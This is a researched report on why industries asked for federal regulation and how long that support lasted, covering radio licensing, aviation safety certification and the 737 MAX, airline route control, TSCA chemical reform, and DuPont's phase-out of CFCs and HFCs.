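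A serious challenge to federal control came after the FCC issued rules in 1941 on network practices that it said were preventing the fullest use of radio in the public interest. The National Broadcasting Company (NBC), which RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse had formed in 1926, fought the rules up to the Supreme Court. In 1943 the court rejected the idea that the commission could deal only with engineering problems, and held that refusing a licence did not violate free speech. Broadcasters lost another free-speech case in 1969, over a duty to give airtime to other speakers.

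NBC and a rival network, CBS, were resisting the FCC's power over their own business, but NBC was not asking for an end to licensing. During the Second World War, both networks petitioned the FCC to move all FM stations, which competed with them, to different frequencies. FM was a newer technology with better sound, and the move made its existing transmitters and receivers obsolete.

NBC's position in 1943 was not far from the industry's in 1925, when the conference's legislation committee had asked for federal control of interference but not of station management. This makes it hard to say when support ended, and the clocks give different answers for the association and for NBC:

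| Clock | Start | Stop | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to statute | November 1925: the association asks for a licensing law | 23 February 1927: Radio Act | 1 year 3 months |
| Statute to campaign | 23 February 1927 | 1941–43: NBC fights the network rules | About 14 to 16 years |
| Request to reversal | November 1925 | No reversal on licensing by 1943 | At least 17 years |

The last figure is a minimum, because Hazlett and other historians record no campaign by the association to end licensing in those years. Counting from the first conference, in February 1922, would lengthen the time from request to statute to five years, but mainly officials and engineers attended that conference. NBC's case ends only the second period, because the power it challenged was in the 1927 act but the association had never asked for it.

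### Error, bargain or fear of monopoly?

Scholars disagree about why Congress chose to license stations instead of letting them own their frequencies. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that licensing was a mistake. Lawmakers thought the government had to allocate frequencies because there were too few for everyone, but Coase pointed out that nearly everything people buy is scarce. A piece of land cannot be both a wheat field and a car park, and the usual solution is to give someone the exclusive right to use it and let them sell that right. Coase thought the government should have sold frequencies to the highest bidder.

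Hazlett agrees with Coase that frequencies should be auctioned, but not that Congress chose federal control by mistake. In early 1926 the Commerce Department's top lawyer told senators that stations were being sold and that the department let buyers take over their frequencies. Representative Wallace White, who wrote the House bill, said the 1927 act was needed partly to keep courts from awarding frequencies to whoever had used them first. Both men understood private ownership and rejected it, which is strong evidence against Coase's account.

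Hazlett thinks Congress and the established stations struck a bargain in which the stations got free frequencies and protection from newcomers, and politicians got influence over a powerful medium. He thinks the *Oak Leaves* ruling prompted the deal. That is a lot to attribute to one state court's decision, and the economist Charlotte Twight objects that Congress was moving towards a law months before it.

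In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, Moss and Fein (2003) accept that Coase misread the history, but they think members of Congress were sincere when they repeatedly warned that a few owners might come to control what the public heard. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued that anyone could start a newspaper to compete with a newspaper trust, but the limited number of channels would protect a radio trust from new competitors. Moss and Fein compare selling frequencies to selling votes, which would be efficient in the economist's sense but which few people would want.

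Two facts count in their favour. Johnson voted against the House bill because he thought it too weak on monopoly, which someone using monopoly as an excuse would not do. The ban on foreign owners also left every station with fewer possible buyers, so the established broadcasters had no obvious reason to want it.

The commission's conduct is harder for Moss and Fein to explain. It kept the band narrow and gave non-profit stations the worst hours, which were strange choices if the aim was to have many independent voices. Moss and Fein concede that commercial stations gained from the beginning, but suggest that officials may have seen bland national networks as unlikely to abuse their political power.

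*The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 2014) follows up the 1990 article by examining the 1934 act. Hazlett replies that Congress had watched the commission for seven years before re-enacting the law, and could have changed it if members had wanted diverse voices or had made a mistake. This is better evidence of what Congress would accept than of why it acted in 1927, because by 1934 the stations that had lost their licences were gone and those that remained had good reason to defend the system.

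## Why has the aviation industry supported safety certification for so long?

Aviation companies were asking Herbert Hoover for rules while he was trying to keep radio stations off each other's frequencies. In 1921 more than fifty executives from aircraft makers, engine makers and would-be airlines petitioned the president for federal leadership. That December Hoover remarked that aviation was the only industry that wanted the federal government to regulate it. The archivist Charles Downs calls this not quite accurate in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, and by 1925 broadcasters were making a similar request. But aviation's support has lasted far longer. A century later aircraft makers and airlines still back compulsory safety certification, although makers have pressed to do more of the checking themselves.

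### Why the industry asked

After the First World War, the government sold thousands of surplus training planes cheaply. Young pilots bought them and toured the country, selling rides and performing stunts. No federal law regulated who could fly or what condition a plane had to be in.

The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's main trade body, cited accident figures when it asked Congress for a law. According to TIME's *Aeronautics*, it counted 1,200 civilian planes in 1922, half of them operated by established companies. Those companies had 12 accidents, which injured seven people, while touring "gypsy" pilots had 122, which injured a hundred. That is about two accidents per hundred planes for the companies and twenty for the gypsy pilots. The chamber was comparing its members with their cheapest competitors, and its figures do not show how much each group flew.

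A licensing requirement would have helped the established companies by grounding some cheap competitors and by preventing those competitors' crashes from frightening everyone's customers. Hoover emphasised the second benefit in 1921, when he said that licensing pilots would keep civil aviation from getting a bad name as a stunt.

Insurance was another difficulty. Insurers lost heavily on aircraft from 1919 to 1921, and by January 1922 they kept raising their rates while covering less, and the industry was demanding an explanation (Aviation Week, 1922). Soon after the war, Cowles had explained in *Aircraft Insurance*, a paper for a society of actuaries, that there were too few planes to spread the risk and that most of them flew in races and exhibitions. Cowles also cited military figures from six months of the war, when only about 2.5% of accidents came from a failure of the plane. On those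 figures, licensing pilots would have prevented far more accidents than approving designs, though the army probably maintained its planes better than a touring pilot did.

States were also starting to write their own rules. In 1923 Maine required pilots to hold a licence and owners to register their planes (Maine Legislature, 1923), and a companion Maine law required a separate permit to carry paying passengers. A New York bill the next year would have required every civil aircraft in the state to be registered (Aviation Week, 1924). An airline flying between cities could have needed different papers at each stop. This resembles the defensive pre-emption that DeShazo and Freeman found in the car industry, except that Maine agreed in advance to accept a federal licence in place of its own, so the industry was not fighting a state determined to keep control.

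The companies also wanted public money. The *Eighth Annual Report* of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body, attributed commercial aviation's slow progress in 1922 to a lack of airways, landing fields and federal licensing. Of these, only licensing imposed duties on the industry. Lighted airways and government mail contracts made the whole package attractive, and firms might have been less eager to ask for licensing alone.

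### Five years from request to statute

In January 1923, Aviation Week wrote that every organisation directly concerned with aeronautics had called for federal regulation, and that few others were interested. Nick Komons argues in *Bonfires to Beacons*, the Federal Aviation Administration's official history of the period, that Congress had no popular mandate to act while only the industry was pressing for regulation. Downs adds that the companies distrusted one another, politicians suspected an "aviation trust", and defenders of states' rights feared a federal takeover.

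In February 1925, Congress transferred airmail routes to private contractors. The guaranteed revenue drew large companies and influential investors into aviation. The transfer also meant that pilots without a federal licence would carry the US mail. The same year, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*, the industry helped write a voluntary safety code that covered pilots' qualifications and traffic rules. Unlike Hoover's informal management of radio, the code did not persuade Congress that a law could wait.

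That autumn, after the crash of a navy airship, General Billy Mitchell accused the government of criminal neglect of aviation. President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, partly to keep Congress from adopting Mitchell's more radical plans. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, the board recommended federal certification of aircraft and licensing of pilots. The Senate passed a bill in December 1925 and the House passed a stronger one the following April. Their compromise required federal licences only for interstate and international flying, but everyone on the airways had to obey federal traffic rules. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, just under five years after the executives' petition.

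Komons credits the 1926 law "in large measure to the political skills of Calvin Coolidge". Seyer (2014), in *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System*, puts more weight on foreign influence. Pilots flying between the United States and Canada needed compatible rules, and American officials borrowed principles from a 1919 international convention that the United States never joined. Komons's account better explains why Congress acted when it did, while Seyer's better explains the form the rules took.

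### An early regulator close to the industry

The Commerce Department now had to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Its first aviation chief, William MacCracken, had helped draft the law and, according to the FAA chronology, had been general counsel to an airline that carried mail under contract. His office at first kept the findings of its accident investigations secret. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) describes how the press and politicians pushed the office to reverse this policy, with the decisive pressure coming after a 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne.

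Makers soon asked for easier rules. Under MacCracken's successor, TIME reported, the trade body pleaded for "greater liberality" to help its members sell planes. It wanted student pilots to be able to take lessons without a permit or medical examination, and it wanted federal inspectors to go back to testing new planes at each factory instead of at only a few sites. The industry was bargaining over details and still supported certification, and makers at that time wanted federal inspectors in their factories.

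### How a new aircraft type gets approval

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which dates from 1958, now runs the system. A maker of a new airliner goes through these steps:

1. The maker applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. The FAA decides which version of the safety rules applies, usually the one in force on the application date, and writes special conditions for features the rules did not foresee.
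2. The maker submits certification plans that say how it will prove that the design meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight. The FAA decides which results its own engineers will check and which it will leave to approved employees of the maker.
3. The maker carries out the tests. An airliner's wing, for example, must survive one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds.
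4. FAA pilots and engineers check the parts they kept for themselves, and the agency issues the type certificate.
5. The maker obtains a production certificate, which shows that its factory can build the design correctly every time.
6. Each finished plane receives its own airworthiness certificate before an airline may fly it.

If a fault appears later, the FAA can order every operator to fix it.

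The rules for equipment depend on how bad a failure would be. A failure that would destroy the plane must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 5,000 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have a given failure of this kind about once in 67 years. A failure that only adds to the pilots' workload may happen as often as once in 100,000 hours, so the maker's classification of a failure greatly affects how reliable the equipment must be.

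### What the certificate is worth to a maker

An American certificate helps manufacturers sell planes abroad, because the United States has agreements with the European Union and other governments under which foreign regulators accept much of the FAA's work. Insurance policies commonly require a valid airworthiness certificate, so an airline could hardly operate a plane without one.

Certification also protects each company from the effects of other companies' accidents. In 1995 the FAA proposed holding small commuter airlines to the large airlines' standards, partly because passengers no longer told them apart. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the proposal, quotes the agency as saying that crashes damage public confidence in flying, perhaps more than accidents do in any other kind of transport. The institute replied that small airlines could adopt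 stricter standards voluntarily and advertise them. But an airline that advertises its safety also reminds customers of the danger.

*Insuring Aviation Safety*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that FAA approval makes all airlines look equally safe, so nobody shops for the safest. If so, an airline gains little by being safer than the rules require. But airlines still have a reason to want official approval, because every major crash revives passengers' worry about flying.

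Certification also makes it harder for new manufacturers to compete. China's state-owned Comac has sold its C919 airliner at home since Chinese regulators approved it in 2022, but in 2025 the head of the European regulator said European approval would take another three to six years. Boeing and Airbus benefit from such delays without having to ask for them, which gives them another reason to leave the system as it is.

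### The airline law that did not last

In the 1930s the airlines also asked the government to limit competition. Their trade body, the Air Transport Association, founded in 1936, lobbied for a law to do this. Congress passed the *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938*, which had a separate title on the "economic regulation" of airlines. The government now controlled which airlines could enter or leave the business, where they could fly and what they could charge (Wallin 2023, *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*). Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to become scheduled airlines, and it granted none.

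The Civil Aeronautics Board did not regulate airlines that flew only within California or Texas, and by the 1970s these airlines were charging much lower fares than regulated airlines over similar distances. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised the difference in hearings in 1975. A Senate committee approved a deregulation bill by 11 votes to 2 in October 1977 (Ascik, 1978, *Airline Deregulation*). Most large airlines opposed the reform, but United, the largest, supported it because the board had long refused it new routes. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The board closed at the end of 1984, but the FAA's safety rules stayed in place.

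Congress repealed the law on routes and fares even though most airlines objected. Fare control made passengers pay more, and the fares of local airlines showed roughly how much more. Passengers also paid for safety certification, but they wanted the safety it provided, and there was no comparable airline without certification to show how much it added to fares.

Route limits and safety certification also differed for the airlines. Route limits protected weak airlines at the expense of strong ones that wanted to grow, so the industry's leader eventually had a reason to leave the coalition, as AT&T had in telephones. A type certificate is expensive for a manufacturer to get, but it doesn't limit how many planes the manufacturer can then sell.

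### Who does the checking

The industry may also have kept supporting certification because it came to do so much of the work itself. The first federal certification law, the *Air Commerce Act of 1926*, let the Secretary of Commerce accept reports from "properly qualified persons" employed by manufacturers or owners. The 1958 law that created the FAA kept this power. For decades the agency chose individual engineers inside the companies to work on its behalf, and they answered to the FAA for that work.

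The dangers of this closeness were clear long before the 737 MAX. In 1972 a DC-10 lost a cargo door in flight. The FAA wanted to spare the maker, McDonnell Douglas, bad publicity, so it settled for what Reason calls a "gentleman's agreement", under which the company only recommended repairs. Nearly two years later a DC-10 without one of the recommended parts crashed near Paris, killing 346 people.

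In 2005 the FAA adopted Organization Designation Authorization, a system in which the agency approves a unit within a company and the company selects and manages the unit's staff. Boeing received this authority in 2009. Its unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

Manufacturers still complained that FAA engineers delayed new products by re-examining work the agency had already delegated. The FAA Reauthorization Act, which became law on 5 October 2018, gave them much of what they wanted. It required the agency to "delegate fully" the tasks listed in a company's approved manual unless the FAA found a safety or public-interest reason not to. It also required the FAA to set targets for reducing delays and making full use of delegation. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing and its allies had lobbied for these provisions.

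### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, just over three weeks later, a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. The 2018 law cannot have caused either crash, because the FAA had certified the plane in March 2017, but that certification relied on the system of delegation that the law was meant to extend.

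In both accidents, new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, a relatively mild category, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. That category did not require a second sensor. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the plane's tail surface each time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and the FAA engineers responsible did not fully understand the change.

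The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 by November 2016. A House committee report that year blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in that role who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

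The FAA's decisions also contributed. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying until after the second crash. China grounded them first, then the European Union, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019. European regulators did their own review before letting the MAX return. Boeing lost more than $20 billion, and for a time FAA approval no longer guaranteed acceptance abroad.

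Delegation still had defenders. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and should keep delegation. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Elwell was defending his agency, but full federal checking would be expensive even at a fraction of those figures. An AI agency modelled on the FAA, which some people have proposed, could face the same problem.

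### Delegation since the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 tightened the rules on delegation without ending it. The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf at the largest manufacturers, and companies face penalties for interfering with those employees. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must examine some new features itself before it can delegate that work.

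In 2019 the FAA took back issuing airworthiness certificates for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for Boeing's 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts. The next month an expert group created by a 2020 law reported that Boeing's reorganised approval unit was more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against its staff. The FAA still renewed Boeing's authority to do certification work on its behalf in 2025, for three years. Since September 2025 the FAA and Boeing have taken alternate weeks issuing certificates for some new planes.

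### Shared interest, or a comfortable arrangement?

The industry may have supported certification for so long because safety is good business for everyone in it. The early history favours this view, since makers asked for certification when they expected government inspectors to examine their planes, and around 1930 they wanted those inspectors in their factories. The losses after the MAX crashes also gave Boeing a strong commercial reason to want a regulator that other countries trust.

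The other explanation is that manufacturers kept supporting certification because they gradually took over much of the work. The best evidence is the 2018 law, which limited the FAA's freedom to check their work. Companies that wanted only credible outside approval would not have needed such a law.

After 2019, the FAA took away some of Boeing's authority to check its own work, and Congress added duties. Boeing tried to regain that authority but didn't campaign against certification. This counts against the idea that the industry's support depends entirely on being allowed to check itself. But manufacturers kept most of the delegated work throughout, so nobody knows how they would react to losing it permanently.

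The industry's 2018 request was closer to bargaining than to an attack on the certification system, because the law kept certification compulsory and let the FAA refuse to delegate for safety reasons. On this reading, the industry's support has not ended. Someone who thinks the law stripped the FAA of real power would say that it ended in 2018.

| | Safety certification | Control of routes and fares |
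|---|---|---|
| Industry's request | 1921 | About 1936 |
| Statute | May 1926 | June 1938 |
| Request to statute | Just under 5 years | About 2 years |
| First campaign to weaken the law | None, or 2018 on the stricter reading | United, by 1977 |
| Statute to campaign | At least 100 years, or 92 | About 39 years |
| Request to reversal | At least 105 years, or 97 | About 41 years for United; most large airlines still supported the law in 1977 |

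## Why did chemical makers ask for stronger laws and later try to loosen them?

American chemical makers began asking for a stronger federal safety law in 2009. The existing law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, was so hard to use that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not tried to ban a chemical under it since 1991. Congress rewrote the law in 2016 with the industry's backing. By 2024 the industry's main trade body was suing over rules the EPA made under the new version, and by 2026 it wanted Congress to amend the law again. In 2026, by contrast, makers of refrigeration equipment objected when the EPA loosened rules that bound them.

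### A law that could not ban asbestos

The 1976 Act allowed the EPA to order tests, review new chemicals and restrict any chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". About 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without review. Before the EPA could order a company to test one of them, it needed evidence that the chemical might be harmful, and often only a test could provide that evidence. It also had to write a formal rule each time. Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), told a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in 2009 that such a rule took two to ten years and cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars.

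Banning a chemical was harder still, because the EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling the risk. In 1989 it banned most uses of asbestos, after a decade of work that produced a 45,000-page record. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. Denison said the court had faulted the agency for not examining every alternative to asbestos in every use. George Radanovich, the subcommittee's senior Republican, suggested that the agency had done shoddy work, and quoted the judges as saying they would have been tempted to uphold a ban limited to brake pads and similar products. Even on Radanovich's reading, the EPA would have had to win its case one product at a time. The agency had not attempted another ban in the 18 years since the ruling, according to *Revisiting the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976* (2009), Federal News Service's transcript of the opening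 statements.

### Why the industry wanted a stronger law

The American Chemistry Council, whose roughly 140 member companies made almost 85% of the country's chemicals, had opposed reform for years, according to EDF's *Should we continue to take the chemical industry at its word* (2010). But weak federal law no longer shielded the industry from other governments' rules. The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, required companies to register safety data on the chemicals they sold there. American firms with European customers had to produce that data whatever Congress did, so a similar duty at home would cost them less.

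American states were also passing laws on particular chemicals, and Arnold & Porter (2010), a law firm, thought these made the benefit of a stronger federal role hard for the industry to miss. Retailers were acting too, and in 2008 Walmart said it would stop selling baby bottles made with bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics, although federal regulators still considered the chemical safe. The council's president, Cal Dooley, later complained to the Senate of "unnecessary product de-selection by consumers and retailers", as well as lawsuits and badly designed state and local laws (Dooley (2011), in *It's Time to Modernize TSCA*).

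At the House hearing on 26 February 2009, the chairman asked each witness whether the Act needed reform. Dooley answered, "We support modernization and reform, yes." He also said the law should reflect his members' commitment to provide the information needed to decide whether a chemical was safe. This was a public request for binding duties, so the period of industry support began that day.

Other trade bodies were less keen. Jim DeLisi, speaking for makers of small-batch and custom chemicals, supported "revisiting" the Act but called a sweeping overhaul unnecessary and unwise. The petrochemical makers' association thought the EPA's lack of money was as big a problem as the wording of the law. Small firms that sold little in Europe had the most to lose from new testing duties, so the split fits the rivalry motive. It does not show that the council's members were thinking of their competitors.

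On 4 August 2009 the American Chemistry Council published ten principles for a new law. Companies would have to give the EPA the information it needed, and the agency could demand new tests without first proving a risk or going through lengthy rulemaking. It could impose controls up to a ban. It would judge a chemical's safety without considering cost, and weigh costs only when choosing how to respond. David Kepler, a Dow executive, said nobody should be surprised that the industry wanted more regulation, because it would "give the public confidence in what we do" (Environmental Protection's *American Chemistry Council Calls for TSCA Overhaul* (2009)).

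### Four years without a bill it would back

Two months later Charles Auer, a former director of the EPA's toxics office, and the lawyers Blake Biles and Lawrence Culleen predicted an overhaul within 12 to 24 months. Their *Fundamental Changes Could Be in Store for Regulation of Commercial Chemicals* (2009) cited REACH, state laws and Democratic control of the presidency and Congress. The overhaul took more than six years, partly because the council opposed the first bills.

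In July 2010 House Democrats introduced the Toxic Chemicals Safety Act. Dooley's testimony on the bill was "overwhelmingly negative" and in places contradicted the ten principles, according to *What a Difference a Year Doesn't Make* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). NRDC is an environmental group that wanted a strict law, so it had reason to portray Dooley's council as insincere. The bill did go further than the principles, because it required basic safety data on every chemical and made companies show a "reasonable certainty of no harm", whereas Dooley's council wanted the EPA to concentrate on chemicals of greatest concern.

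That defence is weaker for a Senate bill that a committee approved in July 2012. EDF concluded that the revised bill closely followed all ten principles, yet the council still did not support it. On a strict reading, the window of support closed in 2010 or 2012 and opened again later. But the council never withdrew its principles, which were specific about duties, and in 2013 it found a bill it could support.

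### The bargain over state law

The ten principles contain no request to override state law. By February 2011 Dooley was telling senators that regulating chemicals was "not a job for state or local governments" and that the country needed a uniform national market. Pre-emption of state law then became central to the negotiations.

In May 2013 Senator Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat who had spent years trying to replace the Act, agreed on a compromise bill with the Republican David Vitter. Lautenberg died less than two weeks later. The council endorsed the bill and announced in *ACC to Congress* (2013) that Dooley had urged a House subcommittee to take it up. State officials objected that, long before the EPA did anything about a chemical, the bill would stop them from acting on it. Congress took three more years to settle the terms, and President Obama signed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical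 Safety for the 21st Century Act on 22 June 2016.

The final law protects the industry from state rules only on chemicals the EPA has taken up, and leaves states free to regulate the rest. Once the EPA begins evaluating a high-priority chemical, states generally cannot add new restrictions on the uses being studied until the agency finishes or misses its deadline. If the EPA finds those uses safe, or restricts them, its decision overrides conflicting state rules. States kept the restrictions they had adopted before 22 April 2016, and California kept its older warning-label law.

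### What changed at the EPA

| | 1976 Act | 2016 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering tests | Needs evidence of possible risk and a formal rule | The EPA can issue an order |
| Chemicals already on sale | No duty to review them | The EPA must pick high-priority chemicals and evaluate each within three years, or three and a half with an extension |
| Judging the risk | Costs count | Only risks to health and the environment count |
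| Restricting a chemical | "Least burdensome" method | The EPA must control the unreasonable risk, and considers costs when choosing how |
| New chemicals | The maker may start production after 90 days if the EPA does nothing | The EPA must reach a decision on the risk first |
| Paying for it | Small fees | Larger fees that cover part of the EPA's costs |

The council had asked for most of this. The big exception was the change to the process for approving new chemicals, which Dooley had named in 2011 as one of the parts of the old law that "have stood the test of time and work well". The new requirement applied as soon as Obama signed the law, and by early 2017 about 600 applications were waiting.

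Existing chemicals took much longer. The EPA can spend a year deciding whether a chemical is a high priority, three and a half years evaluating it and two years writing a rule, a total of six and a half years before any extension of the last stage. The agency was also friendly to the industry for part of that time. In 2017 it hired Nancy Beck, a senior official at the council, who rewrote its draft procedures for evaluating chemicals. Companies had little reason to campaign against the law while it restricted very little and one of their former advocates was helping to carry it out.

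### Lawsuits and a second rewrite

The EPA restricted a few existing chemicals without waiting for one of the new evaluations. It banned the solvent methylene chloride in consumer paint removers in 2019 and limited five long-lasting toxic chemicals in January 2021. The first rules based on the new evaluations came in 2024, and the council challenged several of them in court. In one case it joined Olin, a chlorine maker, against the EPA's new ban on the last type of asbestos still in use (Olin Corporation's *Reply Brief of Industry Petitioners* (2025)). Some chlorine plants use asbestos to separate chemicals during production. The failure to ban asbestos had been the best-known argument for reforming the 1976 Act, and that reform made the new ban possible.

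The council also sued over a 2024 rule that banned most uses of methylene chloride. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the same rule (*U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, 2024), so a lawsuit alone does not prove that an organisation wants a weaker law. In May 2025, under a new administration, the EPA told the court that it would no longer defend two of its earlier positions (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that overturned the asbestos ban in 1991, ruled on the case on 15 September 2026 (Bergeson, *The East Fork Decision*, 2026).

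These lawsuits partly continued an argument the council had made in 2009, when it asked the EPA to focus on a chemical's most significant uses. Under President Biden, the agency instead assessed each chemical as a whole. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a Trump administration proposal to abandon that approach, so that the EPA could leave out uses and exposures it thought unlikely to be dangerous.

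The next administration can undo a change of agency policy, so the industry also went to Congress. The EPA's power to charge fees under the 2016 Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, which gave the industry an opportunity to seek amendments. The fees pay for about a quarter of the programme that reviews new chemicals, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). Companies that complain of slow reviews have reason to want the fees renewed, and so do the law's defenders, which makes a renewal bill a good place to add other changes. Chris Jahn, who had succeeded Dooley at the American Chemistry Council, said that "a practical legislative window matters" and asked Congress to combine the renewal with amendments. An expiry date creates a chance to change the law without any accident or scandal, and an industry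 can prepare for it years ahead.

A draft bill that House Republicans published in January 2026 would change the test for when the EPA could regulate new and existing chemicals, and speed up decisions on new ones (Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026)). A narrower Senate draft in February dealt mainly with new chemicals. On 4 March the American Chemistry Council welcomed a Senate hearing on that draft as a step towards making the new-chemicals programme work "as Congress intended" (*ACC Welcomes Senate EPW Review of TSCA Discussion Draft* (2026)).

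Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under Biden, testified that letting a product through when the agency missed a deadline would resemble a return to the 1976 law. *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, a report on the hearing by lawyers on JD Supra, identifies no such route to market in the draft, apart from one special pathway.

Neither draft has become law. According to Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, Congress put off the amendments as the November elections approached, and a stopgap spending law extended the fees only until 11 December 2026. Democrats then won both chambers. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make substantive changes. In early December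 the industry had only days before the fee deadline passed and weeks before the Republican majorities that had written the drafts ended.

### When did the council's support end?

The council still supports a federal chemicals law and has never asked Congress to restore the 1976 version. Its complaint about new chemicals matches what it said in 2011, so on that subject it is trying to recover something it never agreed to give up. The House draft is harder to describe as bargaining, because it would change the conditions under which the EPA may act on chemicals already in use, and the council once asked for the agency to have more power over those chemicals.

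| Clock | Start | Stop | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to statute | 26 February 2009: Dooley's testimony | 22 June 2016: Lautenberg Act | 7 years 4 months |
| Statute to campaign | 22 June 2016 | 2024: lawsuits over the first rules based on the new evaluations; or by March 2026: pressure on Congress to amend the Act | About 8 years, or 9 years 8 months |
| Request to reversal | 26 February 2009 | The same two events | About 15 years, or 17 years |

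The later date is the better end point for the industry's support, because a lawsuit attacks one rule and an amendment would change the law behind all of them. If the council's opposition in 2010 ended the first period of support, that period lasted only 17 months. The statute's timetable also lengthened the second period. If the EPA had been able to evaluate and restrict a chemical in two years, the industry would have had more to fight by 2018.

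### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry group to oppose them and soon cut back its own search for substitutes.

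In September 1986 the industry group and DuPont publicly supported international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont still refused to give up the product. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel that NASA had organised reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

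The management scholars James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont expected to profit from a ban on CFCs. CFCs were an old, cheap product that brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and many companies could make them. A ban would force customers to switch to substitutes, which would be harder to make and sell for more. DuPont was better placed than most of its rivals to develop them. Rebecca Perlman has found a similar incentive among pesticide makers, who have more reason to publicise an old product's dangers as its patent runs out.

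Edward Parson's history of the ozone negotiations gives more weight to scientific assessments than to commercial motives. The timing of DuPont's 1988 decision supports him, because a company planning to profit from a ban is unlikely to have refused one on 4 March and accepted it on 24 March. DuPont also had no finished substitute for most uses of CFCs in 1986.

Scientific evidence explains the 1986 change less well, because nobody had yet established what caused the ozone hole that British researchers reported in 1985. But American firms had already lost most of their spray-can business while European firms kept theirs, and a lawsuit was pushing the EPA towards new rules that would bind only Americans. This gave DuPont a reason to support an international limit, which would bind its European competitors too. DuPont probably acted in 1986 out of fear of American rules and in 1988 because of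 new evidence, and the prospect of selling substitutes made both decisions cheaper.

The treaty came one year after the request, and Congress wrote the phase-out into domestic law in November 1990, four years after the request. DuPont did not turn against the phase-out, and its refrigerants business, which became a separate company called Chemours in 2015, went on to support limits on the gases that replaced CFCs.

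### The gases that replaced CFCs

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not harm the ozone layer, but they trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. In 2015 the EPA restricted some of them. Mexichem and Arkema, which produced older HFCs, sued. Chemours and Honeywell, which had developed newer refrigerants, defended the EPA. Mexichem and Arkema won most of their case in 2017, and California and other states began to write their own limits.

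Chemours, Honeywell and the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), which represents equipment makers, then asked Congress for a national law. A first bill appeared in February 2018, and the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act became law in December 2020. The act cuts the supply of HFCs by 85% by 2036 and lets the EPA restrict their use in particular kinds of equipment.

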